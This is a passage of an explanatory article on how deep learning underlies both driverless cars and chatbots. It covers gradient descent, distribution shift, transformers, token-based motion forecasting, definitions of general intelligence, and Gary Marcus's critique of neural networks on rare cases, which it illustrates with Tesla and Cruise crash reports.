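# Deep learning in self-driving cars and chatbots, and the dispute over whether it can reach general intelligence

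## Deep learning, driverless cars, chatbots and general intelligence

Deep learning is a way of building software in which engineers train a large neural network on examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. Driverless cars and chatbots both use it, and people disagree about whether it can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the software in cars works on the same principles as ChatGPT, and that both struggle in situations unlike their training data. Some critics argue that if years of money and effort have not finished the driverless car, the same method will not produce AGI. Others find the similarity encouraging. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+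 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, meaning that performance improves predictably as models, data and computing power grow. Some people think the question matters less than it seems, because a car that drives itself is worth having whether or not its method ever leads to AGI.

### Training a neural network

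A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on internal numbers called parameters. A "deep" network has many layers. A training program sets the parameters by comparing the network's outputs with a set of examples and gradually adjusting the parameters until the two roughly agree.

Two parameters are enough to show the procedure. Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* reproduces a table of typical stopping distances for a car from the Highway Code, the British rulebook for road users. The distances are 12 metres from 20 mph, 23 metres from 30 mph and 36 metres from 40 mph. These three rows can serve as the training examples. The model can be a straight line, distance = w × s + b, where s is the speed in tens of miles per hour and w and b are the parameters.

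1. Start with w and b at zero. The model then predicts a stopping distance of zero at every speed.
2. Measure the error. A common measure is the average of the squared misses, here (12² + 23² + 36²) ÷ 3, or about 656.
3. Work out how the error changes as each parameter rises a little. Calculus gives a slope of −158 for w and −47 for b, so raising either one reduces the error.
4. Move each parameter a small step downhill. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 7.9 and b becomes 2.4. The predictions are now 18, 26 and 34 metres, and the error has dropped to 17.
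5. Repeat. After a thousand or so further steps the parameters settle near w = 12 and b = −12.3, and the line misses each example by less than a metre.

This loop is gradient descent. Large chatbots get their parameters from refinements of it, with billions of parameters in place of two.

A good fit to the examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new data, since a big enough model can memorise them. Engineers therefore hold some data back and test the model on that. The Highway Code table has no row for 35 mph, but its stopping distances follow a formula: the distance in feet is the speed in mph plus a twentieth of the speed squared. At 35 mph, that gives about 29 metres. The line gives 30, which is close enough.

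In the late 1980s, Pomerleau used the same loop to train a driving network at Carnegie Mellon University, which he described in *ALVINN*. The network had 1,217 inputs (mostly the points of a coarse camera image and a coarse laser range image), 29 units in the middle and 46 outputs. That makes roughly 37,000 parameters. Of the outputs, 45 stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. He trained the network on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, going through the set 40 times. On new simulated pictures, it came within two steps of the correct direction about 90% of the time.

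What the network learned depended heavily on its training data. When every training road had the same width, the units in the middle learned to detect whole roads. When the widths varied, they learned to detect a single road edge. Pomerleau counted this as an advantage because the network learned useful features from the data, without a programmer having to choose them. It also means that the network can drive badly in situations missing from its training data.

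### Distribution shift

At 70 mph, the stopping-distance line gives 72 metres. The Highway Code gives 96, so a driver who relied on the line would need 24 metres more road than expected. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but a straight line approximates that curve well between 20 and 40 mph, so neither the training error nor the test at 35 mph revealed the problem.

Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the situations in which a model is used differ from those it was trained on. There are two obvious ways to fix it, and much of the dispute over deep learning is about which will work.

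- Add examples. With all six rows of the table, up to 70 mph, the best straight line gives 91 metres at 70. But it gets worse at 20 mph, where it now gives 7 metres instead of 12. So the model has to become more flexible as the data grows.
- Build in what people already understand. Suppose the formula has one term that grows with speed, for the driver's thinking time, and another that grows with its square, for the brakes. The original three rows are then enough to give 94 metres at 70 mph.

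The second repair seems to help a lot for little effort here, but only because someone knew the physics, and nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian will do next.

When a model has a single input, it is easy to see where its training examples stop. A street scene or a page of text has thousands of inputs or more, and it can be hard to tell whether a new scene or page lies inside the familiar range. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, the AI researcher François Chollet describes a network that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. The texture was familiar from its training photographs, a standard collection that contained no sofas.

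A shift can also come from the model's own mistakes. Pomerleau warned that a network needs training examples of returning to the middle of the road as well as staying there. If the examples contain only accurate driving, one small error puts the vehicle in a position that no example covers. Shifts also happen over time. *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), from the AA, the British motoring association, notes that the typical stopping distances have not changed since the 1960s. A line fitted to them will keep predicting 1960s braking no matter how much brakes improve.

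### What a language model and a driving system have to do

A large language model works on tokens, units from a fixed list such as words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. After "the car stopped at the red", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "light". The usual error measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. This is 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training lowers the average of this error over a very large body of text. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further so that it answers questions and carries out tasks instead of just continuing a document.

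A driving system must perceive what is around the car, predict what other road users will do, plan a path, and control the steering, brakes and accelerator, all many times a second. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one way to divide this work. One network combines camera, laser and radar data to identify objects and their properties. A second, slower network interprets camera images using general knowledge from Google's Gemini model, which helps with unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire and the lane beside it is clear, geometry alone would let the car drive past, but the second network can identify the fire as a reason to turn around. A third part predicts how other road users will move and generates a path for the car, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it.

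### Levels of driving automation

"Self-driving" covers very different products, so engineers and regulators use a scale from 0 to 5 that the standards body SAE International maintains. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by what the person does and what the machine does. Three of the levels matter most here.

- **Level 2.** The system steers and controls speed at the same time. The driver watches the road, handles whatever the system cannot, and stays ready to take over immediately.
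- **Level 4.** The system does all the driving. If something fails, it brings the car to a safe stop without help, and the people inside are passengers. All this holds only under conditions that the manufacturer has set.
- **Level 5.** The system does the same without those conditions, anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person could drive. A blizzard that would defeat such a person may stop a Level 5 car too.

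The standard calls the manufacturer's set of conditions the operational design domain. These conditions can include road type, weather, daylight, speed and geography. A robotaxi service usually carries passengers only within a set area. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 4 to consumers as driving within "limited service areas". The company can also prepare detailed maps of its area. Waymo treats these maps as an additional input that leaves the onboard computer free to process changes, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

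A service boundary is like deciding to drive only between 20 and 40 mph in the stopping-distance example. It keeps the conditions a car meets closer to its training data, but not completely, because fires and police officers waving traffic through also occur on well-mapped streets.

A system's level of automation alone is weak evidence of how capable it is. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system, which still needs a person ready to take over, faces a much higher technical bar if it drives in mixed traffic and bad weather. A small service area does not prove a technical limit either, because companies also consider revenue and risk when they set boundaries. Where robotaxis operate is therefore not a direct measure of the state of AI.

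### Three meanings of general intelligence

AGI has no agreed definition, and much of the argument about whether deep learning can reach it comes down to what "it" is.

One group of definitions of general intelligence is based on the ability to do intellectual work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper gives equal weight to ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's definition roughly fits this group too, but it is based on jobs instead of abilities: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

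In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system handles new situations, measured by how wide a range it can handle relative to the experience and built-in knowledge it started with. On this view, enough data can make a system skilled at any fixed task, so skill by itself shows nothing about intelligence. A system shows intelligence by learning an unfamiliar task from little experience. Chollet treats a car that can safely handle anything on the road as an intermediate stage short of general intelligence, because it would handle the unexpected only within one kind of task.

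The third meaning adds the ability to act in the physical world. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to argue that language alone is not enough for intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills because they want to measure a mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors.

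The relevance of driverless cars depends on which of these definitions of AGI is used. If AGI means the ability to do intellectual work, a car that gets stuck at a flooded junction is evidence against it only by analogy, because the car and chatbots both use deep learning. If AGI means learning from little experience, that failure bears almost directly on the question. If AGI has to cope with the physical world, driving is one of the things it must be able to do.

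Whether a whole system counts as AGI also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim passed under a purely performance-based definition but failed under the ability-by-ability approach of Hendrycks and colleagues and under Chollet's approach. The economic definition gave no answer because there was too little evidence about machines replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, and newer models might change some of the results. The performance-based and ability-by-ability definitions both concern intellectual performance, but their verdicts differ because being better at many things is much easier than having no serious gaps.

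Forecasts are also sensitive to wording. In a survey of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. These forecasts are old by the field's standards, but the 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding milestones is hard to explain by anything except the wording.

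Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want to drop the term. They argue that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks our survival required, and that a better goal is AI that can learn to do anything important better than people can. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reply that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory or data for that.

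### A short chronology

- **Late 1980s.** ALVINN steers a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus, in sunny weather, at half a metre per second. A conventional program at the same university manages similar accuracy at twice the speed, but it took many months to develop and tune. ALVINN's training took half an hour.
- **Early 1990s.** Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that the network can now learn to drive in under five minutes by watching a person do it, on several kinds of road.
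- **2012.** Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, enter a deep network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label is missing from its top five guesses 15% of the time, against 26% for the best rival. Computer vision, including the kind in cars, moves to deep learning over the next few years.
- **2017.** Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the network design on which nearly all large language models now rest.
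- **2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT at the end of November, and chatbots reach the general public.
- **2023.** A research team reports "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4. As Aguilera Briones tells it, critics largely accepted the account of what the model did and disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

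## How driving systems and language models use the same method

Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that chatbots and self-driving cars both use statistical reasoning to guess the next word or steering input, and that both give heavy weight to recent words or actions. She added that neither can understand the situation it is in. Her account of the method mostly holds up, though whether either kind of model understands anything is harder to settle. The easiest way to check her account of the method is to follow a sentence through a language model and then a street scene through a driving model.

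### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a design for translation.

1. Software splits the text into tokens. The English–German version had a list of about 37,000.
2. The network looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original) that training adjusts. It adds a second vector that marks the token's position, because the later steps would otherwise ignore word order.
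3. An attention step lets each position draw information from the others.
4. A small network processes each position separately. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, six times in the original and many more times in large models.
5. A last layer gives every token on the list a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

For the attention step, the network computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with every key to get a relevance score for each position. It then scales the scores, turns them into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of the values. In symbols:

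attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of a key, 64 in the original transformer. Without the division by √d, long vectors would produce very large scores, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position. Small changes to the parameters would then hardly affect the result, so gradient descent would make little progress.

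In "the car stopped", to use invented numbers, the query for "stopped" might score 0 against "the", 16 against "car" and 8 against "stopped" itself. Dividing these scores by √64 gives 0, 2 and 1. Softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 9%, 67% and 24%. The attention result for "stopped" is therefore mostly information about the car.

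During training, each example already contains the words the model should predict. The network hides them by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives those positions no weight.

Cummings's description is too simple in two places. Attention is not built to give recent words more weight, since it connects distant positions as directly as neighbouring ones. If a model does give them more weight, it is because doing so improved its predictions during training. She also wrote that a language model consults "an archive assembled during training". A transformer can memorise passages, but it stores them in its parameters and has no separate archive to search.

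### Turning traffic into tokens

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to traffic. The model, developed at Waymo, has an encoder and a decoder, like the original transformer. The encoder takes in the road layout, the state of the traffic lights, and the recent movements of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The decoder then generates future movements one token at a time, much as a translation model writes a German sentence after reading the English one.

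Unlike text, movement does not come in separate units, so the researchers had to create a vocabulary of movement tokens. They divided time into half-second steps and distance into bins of about 28 centimetres. Each token gives the change from the previous step's movement, so the zero token means "repeat the previous movement". Because road users usually change speed smoothly, 13 options along each of two axes are enough, giving 13 × 13 = 169 tokens. Encoding each movement directly, with 128 bins along each axis, would require 16,384.

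Here is one prediction of each kind, with invented probabilities. The car has been travelling at 20 mph, or 4.5 metres every half-second.

| Next word after "The driver braked because the light turned" | Probability | Car's next movement as it approaches an amber light | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.70 | two bins shorter (3.9 m) | 0.50 |
| amber | 0.20 | one bin shorter (4.2 m) | 0.25 |
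| green | 0.02 | same as before (4.5 m) | 0.15 |
| all other tokens | 0.08 | all other tokens | 0.10 |

Suppose the next word in the training text is "amber", and the recorded driver slowed by one bin. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm described earlier. It is −ln 0.20 = 1.61 for the word and −ln 0.25 = 1.39 for the movement.

The loss can now be lowered by adjusting the scores. For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the token's probability, minus one if it is the right token. A step of size one subtracts this slope from each score, which raises "amber" by 0.80 and lowers "red" by 0.70. In the driving example, it raises "one bin shorter" by 0.75 and lowers "two bins shorter" by 0.50. The other scores fall by smaller amounts. Both right answers now have a probability of about 50%, and both losses are about 0.70. A real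 training program changes the parameters that produce the scores, using a huge number of examples, but the calculation is the same whether the tokens are words or movements.

Generation works the same way too, and Seff and colleagues even use a sampling rule from language models, which ignores the least likely tokens.

### Several road users at once

A text is a single stream of tokens, whereas several people and vehicles move through a street at the same time. MotionLM handles this with the following formula, in which ∏ means "multiply together":

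P(all movements | scene) = ∏ₜ ∏ₙ P(movement of road user n at step t | everyone's earlier movements, scene)

At each half-second, the model gives every road user's next movement a probability based on the scene and on what everyone has done so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole future. For example, suppose that for the first half-second the model gives 0.25 to a car slowing slightly and 0.8 to a pedestrian waiting. If both happen, it gives 0.5 to the car slowing again and 0.9 to the pedestrian still waiting in the second half-second. The probability of this one-second future is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09.

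The formula assumes that road users do not react to each other within a single half-second step. Seff and colleagues defend this because drivers generally need at least that long to lift off the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes. Reactions between steps do matter, since the predicted paths collided 38% more often in a version without attention between road users.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, also from Waymo. It takes in 5 seconds of history and predicts the next 11 seconds for 8 road users, in half-second steps. Each example therefore has 8 × 22 = 176 motion tokens to predict. Another 673 tokens represent the scene. The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The loss is again cross-entropy, and it fell predictably as computing power grew, as it does for language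 models.

To make the traffic-forecasting model drive, the researchers added a planned route to its inputs and briefly retrained it to output only the car's own movements. In simulation, it generated 128 possible paths at a time. A fixed rule picked a path close to the others, with an adjustable bonus for making progress. The simulated car followed that path for a tenth of a second, and then the process started again.

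This approach also works outside simulation. In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues trained a transformer with over a billion parameters to predict driving as tokens, and used it to plan in real time on complicated city streets. So Cummings's comparison with guessing the next word is close to a literal description of some driving models, though not of all the software in a car.

Her claim about understanding is more doubtful. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving models internally predict where other vehicles are going. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict a nearby vehicle's position one to four seconds ahead from a model's internal numbers. The probes did better with these numbers than with the raw inputs, so the models had computed something useful about where the vehicle would go. When the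 researchers corrected a wrong internal prediction, the model's plan for its own car often improved.

But in near-collisions, the models often registered the dangerous vehicle too late. If understanding includes anticipating other drivers, these models seem to have some understanding, but it is least reliable in the most dangerous situations. They were academic models trained on far less data than Waymo's, so the result may not apply to commercial systems.

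### Modular and end-to-end driving

Driving software used to consist of separate modules for perception, mapping, prediction and planning, connected by interfaces that engineers designed by hand. Separate modules make faults easier to trace, but each interface passes on only the information its designers thought to include. A record of a pedestrian might contain her position and speed but not where she is looking, so the planner cannot take that into account.

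End-to-end driving is meant to fix this by training everything from the sensor input to the driving plan together. If the plan is wrong, the training program sends the error back through the whole network, so the early layers learn which details the later ones need. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article from late 2025, describes how the industry moved in this direction. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that the company had liked explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found it very hard to write human values as code. Tesla switched to end-to-end driving with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, planned from the start to train one network for the whole task.

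Waymo trains its current model end to end, although the model has several parts. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that they can train a system with several parts this way. The parts of Waymo's model exchange learned vectors, but they also produce explicit lists of objects and road features, which other software can check. Many people concluded from Waymo's use of modules that it still relied heavily on hand-written rules, but Understanding AI argues that this greatly exaggerates how different Waymo's approach is.

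The companies still disagree about how many parts a driving system should have. Tesla and Wayve expect a single simple network to work best as data and computing power grow. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that such a design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Each company has an interest in promoting its own design. The designs may also be more alike than the marketing suggests, since Wayve's diagram includes a separate "safety expert" subsystem.

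### Driving models that start from language models

MotionLM is trained like a language model, but only on traffic data. Other researchers have started with a model that has already learned a lot about the world from text and images.

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Waymo used Google's Gemini to plan a car's path. The model takes in camera video, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and writes the path as ordinary text, with coordinates as decimal numbers. This takes more tokens than a special vocabulary would, but makes better use of what Gemini has already learned. The model can also describe the scene, the important objects, their likely behaviour and its driving decision before it writes the path.

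These descriptions improved the planning, but it made little difference whether the model wrote them before or after the path. The model may therefore not have used them to reach its decision. The benefit could come from learning to produce the descriptions during training.

NVIDIA, which makes chips for both chatbots and cars, used a similar approach for its Alpamayo models. The first version, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), is built on a model that handles images and text. It generates a short explanation of what the car is about to do and why, followed by tokens for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path. A second, smaller network turns this output into a smooth path of 64 points over 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA added this network because generating each point as text is slow and does not guarantee a path that a car can physically follow.

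General knowledge from language models does seem to transfer to driving. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on a test of reasoning about unusual driving scenes, while Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's largest driving model, scored 0.433. A high score on this reasoning test does not mean that GPT-5.5 could steer a car.

### What the companies run in cars

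The software in cars that carry passengers is often less like a chatbot than the research models above are.

- **Waymo.** The robotaxis run small versions of the Waymo Foundation Model, the combination of a fast sensor network, a slower Gemini-based network and a path generator described earlier. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the same three parts, with driving actions, predictions about other road users and text among the outputs. EMMA was a research model. The company's two public accounts of its current software do not mention motion tokens, so the path generator may or may not use MotionLM's vocabulary.
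- **Tesla.** As of late 2025, the company described a single end-to-end network that uses ideas similar to EMMA's. In customers' cars this is a Level 2 system.
- **Wayve.** Also as of late 2025, its cars used one transformer-based model for the whole driving task. The company was still preparing to commercialise it.
- **NVIDIA.** The company supplies software called DRIVE AV for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where NVIDIA describes it as Level 2 driver assistance. The published Alpamayo models run in data centres, where developers use them to train and test smaller models for cars.

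The first CLAs probably did not have models derived from Alpamayo. In January 2026, Electrek reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had confirmed that the CLA would ship with Alpamayo's reasoning abilities. But in August, NVIDIA said it expected the first production cars with models derived from Alpamayo around late 2026 or early 2027.

### What cars and chatbots do not share

A chatbot receives text, whereas a car has to work out what is around it from raw sensor measurements. Waymo argues that this takes cameras for signs and colours, lidar (laser ranging) for precise shapes and distances, and radar for speed and for seeing through rain or fog. Tesla relies on cameras. MotionLM makes its predictions only after other software has identified the objects in the scene, so if that software misses a cyclist, good predictions about everyone else will not help. That software usually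 uses deep learning too, but it typically learns from labelled examples instead of by predicting the next token.

The training data also differ. In ordinary text, nearly every token is both an input and something to predict. In a driving example, a model may take in thousands of tokens from camera images and get only a few movements to predict. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) call this a "supervision deficit" in *DriveVLA-W0*, and found that it can make a large model drive worse than a small specialised one. They addressed this by training the model to predict future camera images as well. Driving data are also scarcer than text and, as Jeon and colleagues note, most of them show people driving straight ahead with little happening.

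Driving systems have less time to compute than language models. A language model can often improve its answer to a difficult question by generating a long chain of reasoning first, while the user waits. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in the 99 milliseconds that *Alpamayo-R1* needed for each plan in road tests. Considering more possibilities also takes longer. MotionLM needed 28 milliseconds to generate 32 possible futures for two road users, and 138 milliseconds for 256. Waymo says that models combining vision and language are too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space on their own, so its faster network handles sudden events such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

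The model also has to run on a computer that fits in the car. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and used about 76 gigabytes of memory in one of NVIDIA's tests with seven cameras, but the company's computer for cars has 64 gigabytes. Engineers usually deal with this by distillation, training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" that runs in a data centre. Waymo does this for its robotaxis and says the students keep the teachers' superior performance.

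Some driving tasks may not need a huge model. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same amount of training computation, the best model for predicting traffic was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Their largest traffic model had 118 million parameters. But its input was a structured list of objects and roads. A model that also had to interpret camera images would probably need to be bigger.

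Finally, mistakes are more dangerous on the road. As Cummings says, a language model may produce nonsense, but a car can kill someone. Acting on a chatbot's bad advice can also harm people, but they usually have time to check it first.

Cross-entropy doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. In the example of the amber light, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to what the driver actually did, whether the rest of the probability went to braking slightly harder or to speeding into the junction. Developers therefore need another way to teach a model which mistakes are serious. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Waymo uses it to train its driving model in simulation, where a crash hurts no one. Chatbot developers use it too, so Cummings's account of guessing the next word or steering input now leaves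 out part of how both kinds of system are trained.

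## The case that deep learning fails on rare cases, in cars and in chatbots

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has been making this case in one form or another since the 1990s. Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, calls machine learning "lousy at outliers", meaning that it often does absurd things in unusual circumstances. He thinks this explains the trouble with both driverless cars and chatbots, and that nobody can be close to AGI without a general solution to it. As premises, the argument runs:

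1. Neural networks generalise well near their training examples and badly far from them.
2. The world keeps producing cases that are far from any training example.
3. General intelligence requires handling such cases.
4. So deep learning alone will not produce general intelligence.

The word "alone" matters, because Marcus wants to keep deep learning and add something to it.

### The even-number experiment

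The evidence for the first premise goes back to Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*. He gave small neural networks the very simple task of repeating a number written as ten binary digits. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers learned this easily. Marcus then trained networks on only the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so no training example had a 1 in the last place. Given ten 1s, these networks returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the number of units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. When Marcus informally asked adults about a five-digit version, they consistently expected all 1s.

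The cause lies in the training rule. For a connection into an output, the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the unit the connection comes from

A similar rule adjusts the weights on the connections from the inputs. The last input was always 0 in training, so its weights never changed from their random starting values. The correct last output was also always 0, so the network learned to produce 0 there whatever the input. The rule also adjusts the weights into each output independently of the other outputs, so training nine outputs to copy their inputs did not train the tenth to do the same.

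Marcus also taught a network to copy all ten digits before training it to reverse the order of digits, again using only even numbers. The network still could not reverse odd numbers. People who see that W X H becomes H X W can easily turn S O C into C O S.

The rule "the last digit is always 0" fits the training examples, although people infer a different rule from them. Marcus therefore did not call the network's answer wrong in any absolute sense.

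The experiment's implications for current language models are less clear. Marcus also trained a network on sentences like "a rose is a rose", and it could not complete "a blicket is a" because "blicket" had its own input and output units, which were untrained. A modern language model splits an unfamiliar word into familiar tokens, and attention lets it copy material from earlier in the text, so the 1998 proof does not apply directly. Marcus himself argued that a network could succeed if it contained a mechanism for handling variables, and attention may partly provide one.

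He thinks the problem remains. In an interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, he said that networks approximate functions without learning them, and cited work by six Apple researchers as evidence that they still break down far from the training data. Newer models can handle many more unfamiliar problems than older ones could, so how far they generalise now has to be tested and can't be deduced from the 1998 result.

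### Abstract rules and hybrid systems

Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker had earlier taken part in a dispute over the English past tense. Some researchers wanted a single network to learn every verb by its similarity to other verbs. Such networks could make strange mistakes with regular verbs, of a kind that children rarely make. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus recalls one that gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

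Marcus and Pinker proposed two systems for forming the English past tense. A network handles irregular verbs such as "sing", which becomes "sang", where similarity to other verbs helps. A rule handles regular verbs by adding "-ed" to any verb stem. Pinker's example was a sentence in which Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev. Nobody has heard the verb before and it sounds like no other English verb, but the rule still works because the stem is a variable, like x in an equation, and the rule does the same thing to every value.

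Marcus thinks abstract rules avoid the problem of outliers. He argues that a car needs a general rule against running into big things that applies whether or not the car has seen a particular thing at a particular angle.

Researchers disagree about whether people work this way. Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could extend abstract patterns to new words. McClelland and Plaut replied that the infants might have been using statistical information instead.

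The 2018 appraisal lists ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. Marcus traces many of them to the failure he had found with even numbers. He also cites an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added irrelevant sentences to reading-comprehension passages and found that the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Those models are long out of date, but they showed that a model can score well on a test while using a shallow method.

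Marcus's remedy is a hybrid system that uses neural networks for perception and symbolic methods (explicit rules and variables) for inference and abstraction. He concedes that symbolic systems have often been brittle by themselves. Another difficulty is that a car's rule against hitting large objects can work only when another part of the system detects one, and in his design that part is a neural network.

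### An overturned trailer

At about 2:30 in the morning on 5 May 2021, Steven Hendrickson was driving to work through Fontana, California, in a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, turned on. The car hit an overturned truck, and Hendrickson died. In a Wall Street Journal video about the crash, transcribed on VoiceTube, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Philip Koopman gives the explanation that Marcus likes to quote: the system had not trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer, so "it just didn't know what it was", whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road.

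That is probably only part of the explanation. Tesla said the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun braking before the impact. If so, it detected something, but too late. Experts in the same video blamed Tesla's reliance on cameras. Lidar can detect a solid object ahead without recognising what it is, so it might have prevented the crash even if the network generalised no better.

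Loveday (2020), in *Watch Tesla Model 3 On Autopilot Crash Into Overturned Semi Truck*, had reported a similar crash eleven months earlier, presumably also on Autopilot. A company can know about a kind of case long before it has enough examples to train on.

Language models have made a similar mistake with spelling. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. A person who has never thought about the question can count the letters, just as a driver who has never seen an overturned trailer can see that it is large. The input is again part of the problem, because the model receives tokens instead of letters.

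### A bus that bends

In March 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Cruise's model had estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and discarded lidar data that showed the correct position. Citing the crash, she warned that a model can fail when a fleet moves to a city with different buses.

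Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the road-safety regulator, gives a different cause. The car first detected both sections of the bus, which was pulling out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front. The software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, injuring nobody. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, its cars encountered buses like this every day, and the company installed a fix across the fleet within two days.

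Cruise had an interest in making the fault look small, but its account is much more detailed than Cummings's. If it is right, this is an awkward example for Marcus, because the bus was familiar and the software applied a sensible general principle, that connected sections move together. The software erred by giving that principle more weight than the slowing rear section directly ahead. Cruise did not state in the filing whether engineers wrote this part of the software by hand or trained it.

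The encounter was rare because of its combination of positions, speed and timing. Combinations are harder to cover than objects. If each of those three factors has 20 meaningfully different values, one encounter with one bus already has 8,000 versions.

Chatbots can also make mistakes when a question resembles a familiar one. Hoffmann cites an example that Marcus had pointed out earlier. Language models given river-crossing puzzles, in which someone must ferry passengers under certain restrictions, proposed solutions that looked like the right answer but included things the question had never mentioned. The puzzle's familiar form seems to have influenced the solutions more than its actual wording did.

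### An abandoned left turn

In June 2022 another Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across oncoming traffic, braked hard halfway through and stopped in the intersection. An oncoming Toyota Prius hit it, and passengers in both cars were hurt. According to Cummings, the robotaxi had predicted that the Prius would turn, which was physically impossible at the Prius's speed, and uncertainty then led the robotaxi to make the worst possible decision.

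Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) makes the prediction look more reasonable. The Prius was going about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. A right turn would have taken it into the robotaxi's path, so a safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked to avoid a head-on collision. But the Prius then left the lane and went straight. The police found its driver most at fault. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type.

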